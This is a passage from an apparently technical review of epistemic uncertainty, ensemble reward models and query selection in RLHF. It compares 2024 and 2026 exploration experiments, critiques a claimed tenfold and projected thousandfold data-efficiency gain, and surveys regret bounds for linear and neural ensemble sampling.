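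Disagreement seems to be an unreliable guide to error on responses unlike the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more as PPO moved the policy away from its starting point, so disagreement carries some information about the shift. But the lists and long summaries were also far from the data, and the ensemble members agreed on them. Afrin and Shihab cite Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that estimated uncertainty in language reward models was only weakly related to error. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measures the effect of distance directly, but in networks that predict how an environment will change, not in reward models. Across five random seeds, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 in situations close to the training data and 0.03 under random actions. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance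 from the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

A Bayesian layer accounts for such distance, since its uncertainty grows with the size of the features, but a policy may still exploit length. Suppose the data support a small preference for longer summaries, with an estimated slope five standard errors above zero. If the learner subtracts two standard errors, the pessimistic reward still rises with length at 60% of the estimated rate, however long the summaries get. Subtracting 65 standard errors would stop this, but it would also block every improvement supported by less evidence than that.

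## Epistemic networks as a guide to exploration

Disagreement between reward models can also guide which responses to compare. A bad uncertainty estimate does less damage here than in a pessimistic ensemble, because a poorly chosen comparison wastes only one preference label.

### Two reasons to predict 50%

A reward model may give each of two responses a 50% chance of being preferred because people are evenly split, or because it has no data on anything similar. Disagreement among people is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however many answers the learner collects. Uncertainty from lack of data is epistemic, and more answers reduce it. Only epistemic uncertainty should guide which pairs the learner asks about, because if 1,000 answers about a pair have split evenly, one more barely changes the estimate.

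A single reward model outputs 50% in both cases, but an ensemble can tell them apart. Suppose three members predict how far the first response in each of two pairs is ahead of the second:

| Pair | Predicted leads | Chance that the first response wins | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 52.5%, 50%, 47.5% | 50% | 0.0004 |
| New | 2, 0, −2 | 88%, 50%, 12% | 50% | 0.097 |

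A learner that queries the pair with the highest variance picks the new pair. If the judge prefers the first response, Bayes' rule raises the first member's weight from 33% to 59% and lowers the third member's to 8%. The same answer about the familiar pair would change these weights only to 35% and 32%.

The rule uses the variance of the predicted probability, not of the reward. Three members that predict leads of 3, 5 and 7 differ widely on the reward, but they give winning chances of 95%, 99.3% and 99.9%, which have a variance of only 0.0004. All three predict the same answer, so the learner would gain little by asking.

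### Random networks that never train

An epistemic network is a reward model $r(x,y\mid z)$ with an extra input $z$, called the epistemic index, which the learner draws at random. If the predicted reward for a fixed prompt $x$ and response $y$ varies a lot with $z$, the data do not yet determine that reward. In the simplest version, $z$ specifies which member of an ensemble to use.

Ensemble members trained on the same data can agree even where there are no data. Randomized prior functions prevent this by making each member the sum of a trained network and a "prior" network with fixed random weights. Where there are data, the trained network learns to compensate for the prior network. Elsewhere it has no data from which to learn this correction, so the members continue to disagree.

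In a simple example, the ensemble members estimate a single unknown number from measurements with noise of standard deviation 1, and each member's prior value comes from a standard normal distribution. With a quadratic penalty of matching strength on the trained part, the spread between members after $n$ measurements is $1/(n+1)$. After nine measurements it is 0.10, but the correct Bayesian uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$. Adding separate random noise to each member's copy of the measurements raises the spread to exactly $1/\sqrt{10}$.

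The experiments with language models described below use random priors or random initial weights but train every ensemble member on the same answers, so the ensembles may become too confident. This may not matter much for the variance rule, because the rule uses only the ranking of the pairs, and in this example both formulas fall as $n$ grows.

### Two experiments from 2024

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) kept the language model fixed and trained only the reward model. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate responses, and the learner chose two to compare. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro judged which of the two was better. The epistemic network consisted of ten small networks that took Nano's frozen features as input, with a penalty for moving away from their random initial weights. In the final test, the learner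 answered each prompt with the candidate its reward model scored highest.

They compared four ways of choosing the pair. Passive exploration picks two candidates at random. Boltzmann exploration favours candidates with a high estimated reward and needs only one reward model. Infomax is the variance rule. Double Thompson sampling draws two ensemble members at random and takes the top candidate of each.

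Double Thompson sampling did best, averaged over five seeds. It matched what passive exploration achieved with 30,000 queries using about a tenth as many. It also did much better than Boltzmann exploration, the best method without uncertainty estimates. Since the language model was the same throughout, this is fairly direct evidence that the uncertainty estimates helped.

Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept refining its estimates of the rewards for responses that earlier answers had already shown to be poor. Similarly, in OPRIDE's robot experiments, choosing questions by disagreement alone did worse than choosing at random on one task.

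They also checked whether the uncertainty estimates were meaningful. The epistemic network predicted single answers about as well as an ordinary reward model, but was much better at predicting several answers jointly. The new pair in the table shows how this can happen. An ordinary model that predicts 50% gives a 25% chance that two judges both prefer the first response. The three members give 35% on average, because if one judge prefers the first response, the first member is more likely to be right.

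Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, also updated the language model after each batch of answers. Their method, SEA, trains an ensemble of small networks on a frozen transformer and draws candidates from the current policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, with policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many queries as passive online learning. Some of this saving comes from also training the policy on comparisons labelled by the ensemble. In an ablation with the smallest model, both this training and the better choice of queries helped.

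XPO, which explores by adding a term to the DPO loss, did slightly better than passive online learning with the smallest model and worse with the larger ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the best way to choose pairs depends on the goal. Double Thompson sampling gave the best responses during learning, which matters when the judges are customers. Choosing pairs purely by uncertainty produced a better final policy. The best final policy came from pairing one response chosen by Thompson sampling with the response whose comparison against it was most uncertain. This partly reverses the ranking of Dwaracherla and colleagues. One likely reason is that SEA trains the policy directly on the chosen pairs, and two similarly good responses provide a weak training signal.

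In SEA's main runs, the simulated judge always preferred the response with the higher reward. Because its preferences had no noise, these runs don't test whether the ensemble can distinguish noise from a lack of data.

### Efficient Exploration at Scale

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. The team, at Google DeepMind, started from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The judge was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses to a prompt and drew its choice between them at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The learner trained on 200,000 prompts on topics such as writing, coding and mathematics, and received one choice per prompt, in batches of 64.

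They compared four algorithms:

- Offline RLHF collects all comparisons from the initial policy, fits a reward model and then optimizes the policy.
- Periodic RLHF collects new comparisons from the latest policy every 400 batches, then retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data so far.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every batch. It samples 16 responses per prompt and has the judge compare two of them at random.
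- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF but uses an epistemic network to choose the pair.

The epistemic network has a main head, which computes the ordinary reward estimate from the transformer's last layer. It also has 100 fixed prior networks and 100 trained "differential" networks. For an index $z$ from 1 to 100, the reward is the main estimate plus the outputs of the $z$-th prior and differential networks. The additional networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. Among the 120 pairs of 16 responses, the algorithm picks the pair for which the predicted probability that one response beats the other varies most across the 100 values of $z$.

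In one example of this rule, a prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

After training, each policy answered 1,000 new prompts, and the same simulated judge compared its answers with those of the initial policy. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000, a measured gain of more than tenfold in data efficiency.

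### Where the tenfold gain comes from

The tenfold figure compares information-directed exploration with offline RLHF, but the two differ in more than how they choose questions. Information-directed exploration updates the policy online, so the judge can compare responses from the improved policy. The online algorithms also train the policy on more pairs per prompt, including the highest- and lowest-scored of the 16 responses. These extra pairs need no answers from the judge.

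A further difference is the affirmative nudge, a small positive number added to the training signal for both responses. The policy update raises or lowers the probability of a response in proportion to this signal, which is otherwise the response's estimated chance of winning minus one half. If that chance is 60%, the signal is $0.1$ for this response and $-0.1$ for the other, and a nudge of 0.02 changes these to $0.12$ and $-0.08$. Without the nudge, the win rate of online RLHF collapsed after a number of batches. A lower learning rate or a return to an earlier checkpoint also avoided the collapse, but with worse results. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge works. One possible reason is that lowering the probability of a bad response moves probability to arbitrary other text, while the nudge favours text that the policy already writes.

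Comparing information-directed exploration with online RLHF would isolate the contribution of uncertainty, since both use the nudge and update online. Asghari and colleagues plot win rates for both, with information-directed exploration ahead, but they don't give error bars or state how many comparisons each component saves. The tenfold gain can therefore be attributed only to the whole system, and the clearest measurements of exploration itself are still those from 2024.

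They say they don't aim to provide enough detail for others to reproduce the results. SEA, which has public code and uses smaller models, offers some independent support for the general approach. But its gain of two to five times is relative to passive online learning, a stronger baseline than offline RLHF.

### The thousandfold projection

The thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. For each of the two algorithms, Asghari and colleagues fit the win rate after $n$ comparisons with the curve

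$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac na\Big)^{-b}$$

and extend it. By this projection, a million comparisons with information-directed exploration would match a billion with offline RLHF, which is 5,000 times the 200,000 comparisons that they compare directly.

On these curves, the number of comparisons that offline RLHF needs grows as a power of the number that exploration needs. Offline RLHF needs 200,000 comparisons where exploration needs 20,000, and a billion where exploration needs a million, which implies a power of about 2.2. If the power were 1.8, offline RLHF would need 230 times as many comparisons as exploration at the million mark, instead of 1,000 times as many. If it were 1.5, the factor would be 70. A modest error in the fitted exponents therefore changes the projection several-fold.

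The curve also assumes that both win rates eventually approach 100%, which under the Bradley–Terry model requires the lead in reward to grow without limit. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, where the language model was fixed, every method's win rate levelled off.

### What a simulated judge cannot show

In both the 2024 and 2026 studies from Google DeepMind, the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a reward that never changes. Its answers contain no preference cycles, fatigue effects or bias towards the response shown first. The epistemic networks assume the same preference model, so these experiments don't show what happens when that assumption fails.

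The simulated judge's noise is also simpler than people's. When Dwaracherla and colleagues asked it the same question twice, it gave the same answer about 62% of the time. They interpret this as variation between raters, because one person would rarely contradict themselves on the same question. Real answers from the same person are therefore correlated, and a learner that treats them as independent can mistake one annotator's taste for everyone's.

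More importantly, the simulator that supplies the training preferences also measures the final win rate. If it overrates long responses or lists, a policy that learns to produce them counts as improved. A more efficient learner may find such errors sooner. The test can detect overoptimization of the learned reward model, but not of the simulator.

Finally, the simulator returns answers immediately. With batches of 64, collecting 20,000 comparisons takes 313 rounds, and in each one the learner has to wait for the answers before choosing the next questions. Offline RLHF can send out all its questions at once.

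### How many members exploration needs

The theory of ensemble sampling concerns how many ensemble members are enough to replace exact Thompson sampling. It covers linear bandits, where an action's expected reward is linear in $d$ features and the learner observes a noisy numerical reward. Each member starts from a random prior and adds its own noise to every observed reward. In each round, the learner draws one member at random and takes the action with the highest predicted reward under that member.

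*Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) proves that with at most $d/2$ ensemble members, the regret on some problems grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose every vector of length at most 1 is an available action. Each action the learner takes is then a combination of the members' initial vectors, and with $d/2$ members these span only half the dimensions. A typical weight vector of length 1 has half its squared length in that span, so the learner earns at most about 0.71 per round, however many rounds it plays, while the best action earns 1.

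To avoid such gaps, the proofs require that in every direction and every round, some fixed share of the members is optimistic. *Ensemble Sampling* (2017) introduced the method, but *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) notes a flaw in its regret proof and gives a new bound for average regret over a prior. That bound is useful only with more members than rounds. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) was the first to show that a much smaller ensemble is enough. Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, have the smallest so far. Up to constants, and up to logarithmic factors in the regret, the results are:

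| Analysis | Members | Regret over $T$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* | $dT$ | $\sqrt{dT}$ on average over the prior |
| *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* | $d\log T$ | $d^{5/2}\sqrt T$ |
| Janz and colleagues | $d\log T$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ |
| Hwang and Oh | $d\log d+d\log\log T$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ |

The last two regret bounds match the known one for exact Thompson sampling. Hwang and Oh need fewer members because they replace all the accumulated noise with fresh noise whenever the data in some direction have roughly doubled. Between replacements the geometry of the data changes little, so the proof can use a coarser grid of directions. In a test with 30 features and 10,000 rounds, 178 members achieved about the same regret as 553 with the older method.

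These tests set the constants to 1. The theorem of Janz and colleagues requires $2000\,d\log(T/\delta)$ members, which is more than 100 million for 4,096 features and 20,000 rounds. Without the factor of 2,000, it would still require more than 50,000. The newer formula doesn't help, because it is smaller only when $d$ is below $T/\log T$, which is about 2,000 here. The regret bound $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ is also vacuous until $T$ exceeds $d^3$, about 69 billion rounds.

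The language-model experiments used ensembles of 10 and 100 members. Ensembles this small could work despite the lower bound, because the bound concerns the worst case and the features of real responses probably vary in far fewer than 4,096 important directions. But theory can't justify such small ensembles without an assumption of that kind.

### Where the proofs stop

Sun, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, extend the theory to neural networks wide enough for the neural tangent kernel to describe them. Regret is of order $\tilde d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, where $\tilde d$ is the effective dimension. The learner chooses from the same $K$ options in every round, which keeps $\tilde d$ from growing with $T$. It needs on the order of $K\log T$ ensemble members, and the required network width grows roughly as $T^{13}$. Their experiments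 used ten members and layers of 20 units.

A fixed list of options poorly describes a language model that receives new prompts. With 20,000 prompts and 16 responses to each, $K$ is 320,000 and $K\log T$ is about three million. In addition, the theorem applies to numerical rewards rather than comparisons.

The larger gap is that features stay fixed in the kernel regime but change during training in the experiment of Asghari and colleagues. There, training the main head updates the whole transformer after every batch, and the 100 differential networks then have to work with the new features. The prior networks' weights stay fixed, but their inputs change, so even these networks are not fixed functions of the text. All members also share the transformer, so if it gives two different responses the same features, no member can distinguish them and the variance of their comparison is zero.

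Their algorithm also differs from ensemble sampling as the theorems define it. Ensemble sampling follows one random member of the ensemble, whereas their algorithm queries the pair with the highest variance and trains its policy on the main reward estimate. A guarantee for their algorithm would have to cover this way of choosing queries as well as the changing features.
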